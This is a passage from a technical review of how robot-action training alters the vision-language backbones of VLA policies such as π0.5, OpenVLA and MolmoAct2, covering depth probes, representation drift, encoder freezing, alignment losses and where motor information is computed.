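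When the team blocked the exchange and also cut off the actions' access to the text, almost no information about the instruction could reach the arm. π0.5 still completed 71.5 percent of the long tasks, presumably because the scene alone indicates the task. With the exchange blocked but the text accessible, it completed 0.0 percent, apparently because text states computed without the image disrupt the expert. A knockout can therefore break a policy by creating states that never occurred in training, so the size of a drop doesn't reliably measure how much the policy needs the missing information.

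(In a separate test with masked images, the paper gives π0.5 only 75.0 percent on the long suite with nothing masked. The two tests may have used different weights or settings.)

For interpreting π0.5's backbone, the image positions matter more than the text positions. The text states drift most, but the action expert hardly attends to them directly. Removing the route from the image positions to the expert at the most vulnerable layer alone cut success on the long suite to 4 percent. Attention from actions to images peaked at the fifteenth of the 18 layers, so a lens reading at the image positions would be most relevant to the action near that layer.

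### Depth perception, layer by layer

In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou measured how well the hidden states at image positions represent depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. They did not examine other positions. They compared MolmoAct2-LIBERO with Molmo2-ER, the VLM it started from, on the same LIBERO frames. For each of the 36 layers in each model, they trained a new nonlinear probe to turn the hidden states into a depth map. The reference depth maps came from Depth-Anything-3, a network that estimates depth from ordinary pictures. The score, $d_1$, is the share of pixels where the probe and that network agree to within a factor of 1.25, after an adjustment for overall scale and offset.

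| Layers (numbered from 0) | VLM | VLA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 | 0.089 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.095 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 | 0.166 |
| 35 (final) | 0.752 | 0.506 | 0.246 |

The VLA scored worse than the VLM at every layer. Over the last eight layers, the VLM's score rose by 0.040 while the VLA's fell by 0.123. Each layer had its own newly trained probe, so a rotation of the states can't explain the gap, and depth information had become harder to extract or had partly disappeared.

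The paper focuses on the late drop, but the VLA also scored low at layer 11, with 0.523 against the VLM's 0.699. That is almost as low as its score at the end of the network. With one probe per layer this may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that the middle layers were unaffected.

To find the cause of the late drop, Hackett and colleagues deleted what three consecutive layers add to the residual stream, either from their feed-forward steps or from their attention steps, and then trained a fresh probe on the final layer. Deleting the last three feed-forward additions raised the VLA's score from 0.506 to 0.584, while deleting the last three attention additions raised it only to 0.537. The same feed-forward deletion made little difference in the VLM (0.752 to 0.767). They conclude that action training repurposed the late feed-forward layers in a way that interferes with depth information.

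The comparison supports that conclusion, but the recovery is modest. It reverses more than half of the VLA's late drop and closes only about a third of its gap to the VLM. The VLA had already scored 0.576 at layer 32, just before the three layers in question, so deleting their feed-forward additions mostly returns the state to what it was at layer 32 and does not restore what the VLM could represent.

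Late layers may be especially able to cause this kind of damage because their additions are larger relative to the residual stream. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the stream is 100 to 1,000 times as large as any single feed-forward addition, but by the end it is only about ten times as large. The late layers also prepare the output, which is action tokens for robot data, and they use the same weights to process the image positions. Training them to produce action tokens could therefore disturb the image states, though the study doesn't test this.

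Other measurements also point to the late layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found the main differences between OpenVLA and its continuous-output version in the final third of the backbone. Dalal and colleagues measured a text CKA of 0.34 in the last layer after plain behaviour cloning. However, a state could lose depth information, such as the distance to a bowl, and still decode to "bowl".

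### Can the study assign the damage to a training stage?

Hackett and colleagues compare only the first and last versions of the model, which are three stages of training apart. They describe the backbone as frozen during the second stage, but *MolmoAct2* reports that the stop-gradient blocked the expert's loss while the loss on text and action tokens kept updating the backbone.

| Stage | Updates | Losses that reached the backbone | Data |
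|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 200,000 | text, action tokens | 90% robot, 10% image-text and text |
| Post-training | 100,000 | text, action tokens | robot, image-text and text |
| LIBERO fine-tuning | 40,000 | action tokens, expert's flow matching | LIBERO only |

(Fine-tuning ran for 50,000 updates, but the team kept the checkpoint from 40,000.)

The backbone changed in all three stages, and the study can't establish which one caused it to lose depth perception. The last stage is an obvious candidate because it was the only one in which the expert's gradient reached the backbone. But that stage also dropped the image-text data and narrowed the robot data to a single simulator, and it made up only 12 percent of the updates. The backbone was trained on action tokens in all three stages. If that training caused the damage, most of it could have occurred before the last stage.

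Running the same probes on the checkpoints from the end of pre-training and post-training would help show when the late drop appeared. If it appeared only after fine-tuning, fine-tuning on LIBERO again with the stop-gradient left on would show whether the expert's gradient or the narrow data caused it. MolmoAct2 tested insulation during LIBERO fine-tuning, but compared success rates rather than probe results.

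### Ten tasks in a row

The closest result to a drift curve comes from continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence, with 10,000 updates per task. From the second task on, half of each batch came from the current task and half from stored frames of earlier tasks. They trained the language model and the action expert with LoRA, and updated all of the image encoder's weights.

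They tested each task right after the robot learned it and again after every later task, in both the original scenes and the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The "later loss" is the average drop in success rate at the later tests, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Suite | Original scenes: success when learned, percent | Later loss | Altered scenes: success when learned, percent | Later loss |
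|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 2.6 | 52 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | −0.5 | 64 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | −1.7 | 47 | 42 |
| Long | 56 | −3.6 | 18 | 16 |

π0 lost almost none of its abilities in familiar scenes, but it lost most of what it could previously do in altered scenes, often after only one or two further tasks.

The hidden states changed much less. Ruiz and colleagues measured the CKA between the model that had just learned a task and the final model, and found little drift in the original scenes. CKA was lower in the altered scenes, by at most 0.02 in the image encoder, slightly but consistently in the backbone's output, and most in the expert. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the recorded movements for the two kinds of scene came from different checkpoints. Even so, the backbone's CKA changed little while the skill was almost completely lost, so an average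 CKA close to 1 is poor evidence that a backbone still works on unfamiliar inputs.

Ruiz and colleagues trained a linear probe to locate the manipulated object in the original scenes. On altered scenes, it did worse than guessing the average position (median $R^2$ of −1.32 in the backbone), but a probe trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the information. They suggest that the information is still there but misaligned, as if rotated. However, they compared two kinds of scene within the same checkpoint, so the mismatch may have existed before any continual learning. They also fitted the probes without regularization, and such probes can fail badly on a new camera angle even if training has changed nothing. Running the same test on π0 before the first task would help show whether continual learning caused the mismatch.

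The study has three limits as a measure of drift over time. Each new task adds both 10,000 updates and new demonstrations, so the effects of more training and more varied data can't be separated. The listed learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak over the first 30,000 updates, which makes later updates smaller than early ones. Each comparison starts from π0 after it has learned a task, so the scores leave out the changes between PaliGemma and π0.

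### Does drift grow with updates or with data?

Most other evidence comes from measurements taken only before and after training, so it can't show how quickly a decline happened. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent after training on robot data alone. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, as with OpenVLA's zero on diagram questions. Mixing in an equal amount of image questions didn't prevent the decline, whereas Lin and colleagues' co-trained backbone improved on most benchmarks.

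How weight drift grows with the number of updates would matter to anyone deciding how long to train. The distance from the original VLM grows in proportion to the number of updates if they all push the weights in the same direction, but only with roughly its square root if their directions are unrelated. In the second case, ten times as many updates move the weights about three times as far. Hidden states need not follow either pattern, because a small change in some weights can alter them a great deal.

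Black and colleagues came closest to separating variety from training length, although they measured behaviour rather than drift. They trained versions of π0.5 on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Each version received 40,000 updates in this stage and saw the same number of distinct samples, so only the variety of homes differed. With more locations, the robot generally succeeded more often in unfamiliar homes and more often picked the object it was told to. It is unknown whether the backbones trained on more homes also stayed closer to the VLM. Varied data might preserve general features because the task needs them, or it might force more of the backbone to adapt.

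A controlled study has to deal with a third quantity, repetition. With $U$ updates, batches of $B$ frames and $N$ distinct frames, the model sees each frame

$$r = \frac{UB}{N}$$

times on average. Anyone who increases the updates on a fixed dataset also increases the repetition. Four runs with batches of 64 would be enough to begin separating the effects:

| Run | Distinct frames | Scenes | Updates | Times each frame appears |
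|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 640,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| C | 640,000 | 3 | 100,000 | 10 |
| D | 6,400,000 | 3 | 100,000 | 1 |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of scene variety. Comparing C with D shows whether repetition matters when the number of updates is fixed, and comparing A with D shows the effect of a longer run without repetition. All four runs should use a constant learning rate, and each should have an insulated and a coupled version.

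To measure drift, researchers would save checkpoints during training and compare each one with the original VLM at every layer. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for small text models, computing CKA with the pretrained model after every epoch of fine-tuning. Because rotation doesn't affect CKA, the comparison for a VLA should also include a logit lens and a measure that rotation does affect, such as the squared difference in Dalal and colleagues' anchoring loss.

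Some of the training needed to study drift has already been done. The four MolmoAct2 versions in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* each had 300,000 updates with the same batch size and learning rates, so probing them would show how action tokens and the expert's gradient affect drift at a fixed training length. MolmoAct2's fine-tuned versions offer a rougher test of data variety. The LIBERO and DROID models started from the same weights, used the same batch size and let the expert's gradient reach the backbone, but DROID has 74,604 episodes from many real locations. Comparing the two models at 40,000 updates would hold training length fixed, though the datasets also differ in the robot's control scheme and in whether they are simulated or real.

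## What happens to the vision encoder's image-text semantics?

Drift can begin upstream of the language model, in the vision encoder that turns camera images into tokens. Many VLMs use SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, so software can name what a picture shows by comparing the picture's features with those of written labels. Robot training normally has no loss that preserves this match, and no one seems to have measured how much of it survives.

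### Matching pictures with captions

SigLIP was trained as a pair of networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. For a batch of $B$ pictures and their captions, SigLIP's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\, x_i \cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

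where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the image and caption vectors, scaled to length 1. The number $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are learned. The older CLIP uses a different contrastive loss and learned from 400 million image-text pairs, according to *From Local Details to Global Context* (2025).

To label a new picture, software encodes candidate captions such as "a photo of a mug" and stacks their vectors into a matrix $W$. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) writes the scores as

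$$u(x) = W z(x)$$

where $z(x)$ is the picture's vector, and the highest score gives the label. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training pictures. It resembles the logit lens, with caption vectors in place of the unembedding matrix, and it fails in the same way if the features move.

Suppose the caption vectors are (1, 0) for "mug" and (0, 1) for "plate", and robot training rotates the image features by about 16 degrees:

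| Picture | Original features | Label | Rotated features | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | (0.8, 0.6) | mug | (0.6, 0.8) | plate |
| Plate | (0.6, 0.8) | plate | (0.35, 0.94) | plate |

A retrained linear probe could tell the two pictures apart even if their captions no longer fit, so its accuracy can't show whether they still do. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), further training of SigLIP raised average zero-shot accuracy, which depends on how well images match text, from 71.24 to 72.15 percent, while probe accuracy stayed at about 70.9 percent.

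A VLM keeps SigLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. During robot training, nothing keeps the image features aligned with the text encoder's caption vectors, and the language model can adapt to the new features. The robot may therefore work well, and the backbone may still represent "mug", even after the image features no longer match SigLIP's caption vectors.

### Why engineers train the encoder

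The caption "a mug on a table" is correct wherever on the table the mug stands, so contrastive training does little to make the encoder record the mug's exact position, which a robot needs in order to grasp it. *ReVLA* (Dey, Zaech and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that CLIP-style encoders are suited to understanding whole images, while robots need pixel-level detail.

*OpenVLA* (2024) tested early on whether to freeze the vision encoder. Earlier work on VLMs had found that freezing it gave better results, but *OpenVLA* found the opposite for robots. With frozen encoders, robots succeeded less often and sometimes moved unstably. All seven billion parameters were therefore trained, including SigLIP and a second encoder, DINOv2, which had learned from images without text. However, the two VLMs in the reported comparison used only encoders trained on image-text data, so the comparison didn't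 test whether DINOv2 needed further training.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer VLMs on two simulated benchmarks. CALVIN counts how many of five tasks the robot completes in a row, and SimplerEnv measures success at picking up and placing objects.

| | CALVIN, encoder trained | CALVIN, frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder trained | SimplerEnv, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
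| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

Having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the drop. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had about twice as many trainable weights as the whole 3B model, but it did worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoder only needed to adapt to simulated images. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict FAST tokens from real robot images, then trained the policy with the encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv was 45.7 percent when the FAST loss had trained the encoder, 28.0 percent when the encoder had also been frozen in the first stage, and 27.6 percent without that stage. Since the first-stage images were real, the gain probably came from information about control. Training the encoder during policy training worked better still, with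 56.3 percent success even without the first stage.

Current systems differ in whether they train the vision encoder. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) notes that many VLAs, including SmolVLA, keep the encoder frozen, but it uses a model with a trained encoder in the hope of getting features better suited to action. GR00T N1 trained its encoder and froze the language model, while π0.5's standard fine-tuning recipe updates both.

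### When freezing works

Some policies do better with frozen encoders. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, tested a small policy that, like OpenVLA, uses both SigLIP and DINOv2:

| Frozen part | Success on familiar SimplerEnv tasks, percent | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| SigLIP and DINOv2 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 |

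The paper concludes that freezing the vision encoder generally helps, but its LIBERO results are mixed. With another small policy, freezing both encoders raised success on the training tasks from 83 to 92 percent, while freezing SigLIP alone lowered it to 73 percent.

Dey and colleagues restored OpenVLA's original encoders during further robot training. Every 10,000 steps, they moved the encoder weights a tenth of the way back:

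$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{OpenVLA}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

The rest of the model adapted as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. The resulting model succeeded in 27.8 percent of trials on unfamiliar objects, compared with 13.5 percent for OpenVLA after equally long training on the same data. Restoring the encoders all at once gave a similar success rate of 28.7 percent.

They conclude from the robot's success that SigLIP regained its zero-shot ability. A better reason to think so is that its weights are the original ones, so it must match images to captions as well as it did before robot training. That doesn't show whether the policy uses this ability. They tested forgetting directly in DINOv2. Depth maps decoded from OpenVLA's DINOv2 lacked detail or collapsed to a constant, while those from the original DINOv2 were good. But DINOv2 was never trained to match images to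 captions, so this isn't evidence about image-text semantics.

The conflicting results may depend on what the frozen encoder already provides. The policies that benefited from freezing had DINOv2, which could supply spatial detail, whereas PaliGemma has only SigLIP. *HyperVLA* (2025) fits this explanation, since a frozen DINOv2 did better than a frozen SigLIP. But a good spatial encoder can evidently still gain from robot training. A fine-tuned DINOv2 did better than either frozen encoder in *HyperVLA*, and in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), fine-tuning the newer DINOv3 raised success from 32.6 to 55.6 percent.

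### Aligning the policy with a frozen vision model

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, tried to limit the damage without freezing anything. (Kachaev also led the study in which a robot arm answered questions by placing a cube.) They fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and added a loss that pulls its states towards the features of C-RADIOv3, a separate, frozen vision model:

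$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\big(P(h_j),\, z_j\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the state at image patch $j$ in the language model's layer 16, $z_j$ is C-RADIOv3's feature for the same patch, and $P$ is a small network that makes their sizes match. The team added this loss to the action loss with a weight of 0.2.

They kept $P$ fixed. When they trained it instead, success on tasks with new objects and instructions fell from 61 to 54 percent, probably because $P$ could adapt to satisfy the loss without much change in the policy's states. The learned matrix in Anchor-Align could adapt in a similar way.

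The team tested robots in altered versions of the training scenes. These are averages over the settings in each group:

| Success, percent | New objects and instructions | Altered visuals | Altered positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53 | 66 | 33 |
| Encoder frozen | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment loss | 61 | 72 | 39 |

Kachaev and colleagues attribute the frozen version's failure to a mismatch between fixed features and changing action layers. This is hard to accept as a general explanation, because those layers train on the same fixed features, and ReVLA succeeded with frozen encoders in the same architecture.

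To see what fine-tuning had done to the features, the team trained linear probes to sort pictures into 100 ImageNet categories:

| Features | Probe accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| C-RADIOv3 | 87.31 |
| OpenVLA with the alignment loss | 82.13 |
| OpenVLA before fine-tuning | 79.88 |
| OpenVLA after plain fine-tuning | 77.48 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by only 2.4 points, though the paper calls this a substantial reduction. The aligned model did better than the model it started from, so the alignment loss added information as well as protecting it. But the table leaves out Prismatic, the VLM OpenVLA came from, so it can't show how much OpenVLA lost in its original robot training.

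The paper's evidence on that earlier stage is mostly visual. In t-SNE plots, the states for "cup", "bottle" and "knife" form separate clusters in Prismatic and overlap in OpenVLA. The main text calls this representation collapse, but the appendix describes the plots as illustrative only and refers readers to the probes for quantitative conclusions. The probes don't cover Prismatic, so they can't confirm the collapse.

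The attention maps, which show the image regions the model attends to when asked about an object, have a similar problem. OpenVLA's attention is more scattered than Qwen2.5-VL's, but OpenVLA wasn't built on Qwen2.5-VL, so robot training may not be the cause. Comparing OpenVLA with and without the alignment loss is fairer, and in that comparison the loss made attention focus more closely on the object.

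A third test does compare OpenVLA with Prismatic. The robot had to place a carrot on the board with a named symbol, while VLMs answered written questions about the same scenes. Prismatic scored 62 percent on both weather icons and public-information signs, while OpenVLA scored 32 and 24 percent. Both scored 69 percent on colours. The gaps may partly reflect the difference between acting and answering questions. The alignment loss improved scores on colours and shapes but left most other categories about the same.

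Other ablations suggest that the image encoder isn't the best place to intervene. Aligning the encoder's output instead of layer 16 gave 55, 66 and 38 percent on the three groups of robot tests, little better than plain fine-tuning except on altered positions. The team infers that most of the degradation happens in the language model's middle and late layers, though task success alone isn't enough to establish where it occurs. Replacing C-RADIOv3 as the frozen model with SigLIP, whose features are trained to match captions, gave 54, 65 and 35 percent, also close to plain fine-tuning.

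The conference version of *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) adds a test that starts from π0.5 weights produced by insulated training. The alignment loss raised average success on LIBERO from 92.6 to 94.4 percent. The researchers describe insulation and the alignment loss as complementary, but insulation affected only the starting weights in this test, and they don't report probes of π0.5.

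### A frozen encoder beside a trainable one

Grover, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, keep one encoder frozen and train another. The policy receives both sets of features:

$$z_t = [\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o_t) \,\|\, \phi_{\text{train}}(o_t)]$$

where $o_t$ is the camera image and $\|$ joins the vectors. For π0, which has one encoder, they add a frozen copy. OpenVLA already has two, so they freeze one of them. Their full recipe also writes actions as strings of digits and adds web co-training.

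The ablations on OpenVLA show what the frozen encoder contributes:

| Success, percent | Familiar visuals | Altered visuals | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 52.4 | 55.5 |
| Frozen encoder only | 55.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Digit strings and co-training | 78.2 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| All three | 78.5 | 76.6 | 76.4 |

Freezing one encoder added 20 points by itself. Once the other two changes were in place, it added almost nothing in familiar scenes but 3.5 points when lighting, textures and other visual details changed. With reworded instructions, it raised success at picking up a can from 62.5 to 84.5 percent but lowered success at moving one object near another from 82.1 to 78.2 percent. The frozen encoder and the other changes seem to provide some of the same benefit.

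The full recipe also did better than plain fine-tuning when linear probes classified CIFAR-10 images. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen encoder or test whether the features still match captions.

If the frozen encoder is SigLIP, its original text encoder can still label the image features while the robot is working. But the policy may rely mostly on the trainable encoder, so a correct "knife" label wouldn't show that the knife influenced the movement.

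### Does gradient insulation protect the encoder?

The stop-gradient also keeps the action expert's loss from training the image encoder, but the action-token and text losses still do unless engineers freeze the encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a FAST loss changed the encoder enough to add 18 points to the robot's success, so an insulated encoder can still change a lot.

Web co-training doesn't necessarily preserve the match with SigLIP's captions either, because the encoder and the language model can change together and still give correct answers.

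No published study seems to test zero-shot matching directly after robot training. The test would take little compute. Researchers would take the image encoder from a trained policy, reattach SigLIP's original text encoder and the pooling step that combines patch features into one vector, and label standard pictures. An intact SigLIP labels 82.0 percent of ImageNet pictures and 96.9 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, according to *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025). It gets only 50.6 percent on PCAM, a yes-or-no test on tissue images. That is close to chance, so a low PCAM score after robot training would not show that the encoder had lost anything.

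The same test should also be run on the original VLM's encoder, because VLM training can change the features too. PaliGemma's training, for example, continued to update the encoder after contrastive training ended. Comparing insulated and coupled policies would show whether the expert's gradient adds to the damage. Repeating the test on robot images would show whether the image-text match holds for the images a monitor would need to interpret.

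## Where does motor information sit when the gradient is blocked?

A stop-gradient stops the action expert's loss from updating the backbone, but some part of the policy must still compute the movements. The insulated backbone may do much of this computation, because the action-token loss still trains it. The expert may instead do all of it and use the backbone only for a description of the scene. Or both may hold motor information in different forms, with the attention layers that connect them translating between the two. No experiment has settled this for an insulated policy, but several recent ones narrow the possibilities.

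### What each possibility predicts

Probes alone can't show where motor information sits, because the scene often determines the movement. Suppose the gripper is at position 2, the spoon is at position 5, and the demonstrator always covers a tenth of the remaining distance. The correct movement is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. This is a linear function of the two positions, so if both can be read linearly from the backbone, a linear probe can predict the movement perfectly even if the backbone never calculates it.

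A stronger test is to edit the backbone's state so that the movement probe's reading changes but the readings for the two positions stay the same. If the arm's motion changes to match the edit, the expert was using a movement that the backbone had prepared. If the motion doesn't change, the expert probably works from the positions.

| Where the movement forms | Movement probe on the backbone | Movement probe on the expert | Editing only the movement in the backbone |
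|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in the backbone | beats the original VLM, even allowing for positions | accurate from the first layers | the arm follows the edit |
| In the expert alone | no better than the original VLM, allowing for positions | improves layer by layer | no effect |
| In both, with a translation between them | beats the original VLM, even allowing for positions | improves layer by layer | the arm follows the edit in part |

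In π0-style models, the backbone cannot determine every movement, because it processes the images and the instruction without access to the noise that the action expert turns into a movement. If some demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, the backbone's states are the same whichever way the robot's arm goes. Those states can represent both options, but the choice depends on the noise, so it happens in the expert.

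Training on action tokens may also put less motor information into the backbone's image and instruction states than one would expect. During training, the FAST tokens have their own positions after the images and the instruction, and the backbone could do most of the motor computation there. Those positions don't exist when an insulated robot is running, so the action expert would have to redo the computation from a description of the scene.

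### Retrieval with the backbone alone

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested what a backbone offers without its action head. They stored about 137,000 frames from LIBERO's demonstrations, each with the chunk of actions that followed it. As the robot works, their program takes the hidden states at the image positions from one backbone layer and finds the eight most similar stored frames. The robot then carries out a weighted average of their action chunks $a_i$:

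$$\hat a(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i\, a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/T}}$$

Here $d(q,i)$ is the distance between the current state $q$ and stored frame $i$, and $T$ controls how strongly closer frames count. The researchers compared nine public models before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. These five differ in which losses reached the backbone during that stage:

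| LIBERO success, percent | Losses reaching the backbone | Retrieval before fine-tuning | Retrieval after | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | flow matching | 86.9 | 17.9 | 71.9 |
| π0.5 | flow matching | 85.4 | 81.8 | 97.7 |
| π0 with FAST tokens | action tokens | 86.6 | 95.0 | 90.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | action tokens, flow matching | 78.6 | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | none (frozen) | 87.6 | 87.6 | 94.9 |

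The training loss can't be the only factor behind the changes in retrieval in this table. Retrieval improved in the models that learned from action tokens and got worse in those that learned from flow matching alone, which would fit the idea that action tokens organize the backbone around movement. But X-VLA and SmolVLA, which also use flow matching, improved by 5 and 10 points.

Retrieval with the fine-tuned backbone beat the full policy for two of the nine models on LIBERO and four on LIBERO-Plus. The widest gap was on LIBERO-Plus, where π0 with FAST tokens succeeded in 25.7 percent of trials and retrieval with its backbone in 74.0 percent. Grachev and colleagues suggest that the action heads of such models don't use everything the backbone encodes. This doesn't explain the result for π0 with FAST tokens, because its backbone predicts the actions itself. The comparison also favours retrieval,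 which searches only demonstrations of the correct task and so doesn't have to interpret the instruction.

Successful retrieval isn't evidence of a motor code either, because the stored demonstrations supply the movement and the features only have to tell similar situations apart. With the same method, ResNet-18, a small image classifier never trained on robot data, reached 88.7 percent on LIBERO and scored higher than seven of the nine fine-tuned backbones.

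The collapse of π0's score is harder to explain. After fine-tuning, its states formed one cluster per task and marked progress within the task less precisely. The median gap in progress between a frame and its closest match in another demonstration of the same task rose from 2.8 to 5.2 percent of the episode. That rise seems small for so large a fall in the score. The full policy still succeeded in 71.9 percent of trials, so the expert evidently had information that retrieval lacked. The expert receives the joint positions directly, uses layers that retrieval did not, and gets finer image detail than retrieval's four regions per camera. Perhaps motor processing moved into the coupled expert during fine-tuning, and the backbone mainly identifies the task. But this public version of π0 also performs well below its published results, so the collapse may come from a flawed training run.

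### Late layers change most

Training on movement may mainly affect a backbone's later layers. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang ran the same images through OpenVLA and its continuous-output version, OpenVLA-OFT. For each layer, they averaged the activations over 50 images per LIBERO suite and compared the two models' averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way.

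| Layers (numbered from 0) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 |
| 31 (final) | 0.917–0.938 |

Versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on different suites were more alike in the final layer, with similarity scores of 0.973 to 0.992. The output format therefore seems to have changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did.

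However, a high average similarity can hide differences. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although their second components have opposite signs. The comparison also leaves out the original VLM, so it can't show how much robot training had already changed the early layers of both policies. Neither policy has a stop-gradient, so the result doesn't show where an insulated backbone would change.

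Grant and colleagues sorted the feed-forward neurons of π0.5's backbone by the words they are associated with. The share associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8 percent in the first layer to 40.3 percent in the last, and the share associated with the gripper rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. They interpret this as a shift from what the model sees to what it should do. But their method put about 97 percent of the last layer's neurons into one of five robot-related categories, which suggests it would link almost any neuron to robotics. The last feed-forward layer's output also never reaches the action expert.

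The most direct evidence on insulation comes from Dalal and colleagues' rebuilt recipe, where a probe recovered little more about the action after robot training than before it. This supports the view that the action expert handles motor control alone, at least in a small model with a short fine-tuning run.

### How movement builds up in the expert

In *PAIR*, Feng, Sun and Li (2026) measured where movement becomes readable in VLA-Adapter's action expert. Using 500 frames from LIBERO's spatial suite, they fitted a separate linear regression after each of the expert's 24 blocks to predict the demonstrated chunk of eight commands. The inputs were the vectors at the action positions. The paper calls these vectors action tokens, but they are continuous and unrelated to FAST's symbols. $R^2$ reached 0.844 only at the last block.

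Task information appeared much earlier than motor information. After the first block, a classifier identified with 97.0 percent accuracy which of ten tasks the robot was doing. The expert seems to encode the task first and compute the movements later. However, VLA-Adapter's expert has access to every layer of the backbone, so some of the late motor information could come from the backbone's later layers.

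Feng and colleagues then added a small module between the backbone and the expert. It uses one cross-attention block and one self-attention block to extract eight "bridge tokens" from the backbone's features, and an extra loss pulls these tokens towards an encoding of the demonstrated actions. A linear probe on the tokens reached an $R^2$ of 0.878 before the expert's first block. A shallow module can evidently recover most of the information about movement from a backbone's features, which makes it plausible that a similar translation happens at the attention connection. But the backbone trained together with the module, so it may have learned to supply motor information. The probed frames also came from the policy's training data.

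Jiang and colleagues looked inside the expert with their action lens, which needs no trained probe. At each layer $\ell$ and denoising step $s$, they compared the predicted action under an altered instruction $q$ with the prediction under the original one:

$$D_q^{(s,\ell)} = \frac{1}{d}\left\|\hat a_q^{(s,\ell)} - \hat a_{\text{orig}}^{(s,\ell)}\right\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the number of actions. Naming an object absent from the scene changed the predictions least, naming another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. The differences generally grew towards the later denoising steps.

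The instruction therefore affects the movement while it is being formed. But $D$ ignores direction, so a prediction that shifts towards the requested object scores the same as one that shifts equally far away from it. Like the logit lens, the lens is also weak at early layers. Jiang and colleagues describe its readings as diagnostic, not calibrated predictions of what the robot will do.

### Replacing the expert's states

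One intervention on π0.5's expert had a large effect that is easy to overinterpret. Grant and colleagues recorded the expert's states at all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 while the robot did one task, then wrote them into the expert while the robot was given a different task. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's actions were more like those from the recorded task than those for the current one. With random vectors of the same size, this happened in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, about the rate expected by chance. In 50 trials on a physical arm, the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording, and the arm went to the old location every time.

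They conclude that the expert runs motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. But layer 17 is the expert's last layer, and the policy computes its action from that layer's output at those 50 positions, so overwriting all of them comes close to replaying the recorded commands. A replay would miss a moved object no matter where in the network the policy had first worked out the robot's movement, so the experiment provides little evidence about where that happens.

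Their test on SmolVLA, a smaller policy, is more informative because it replaced only the outputs of feed-forward layers, so the rest of the residual stream could still respond to the current scene. With the expert's outputs replaced, the robot followed the recorded task in 78.6 percent of episodes and tended to reach for the wrong place. With the VLM's outputs replaced, it followed the recorded task in only 25.6 percent and tended to stall. This supports the idea that the two components have different roles, with the expert holding most of the detail about how to move.

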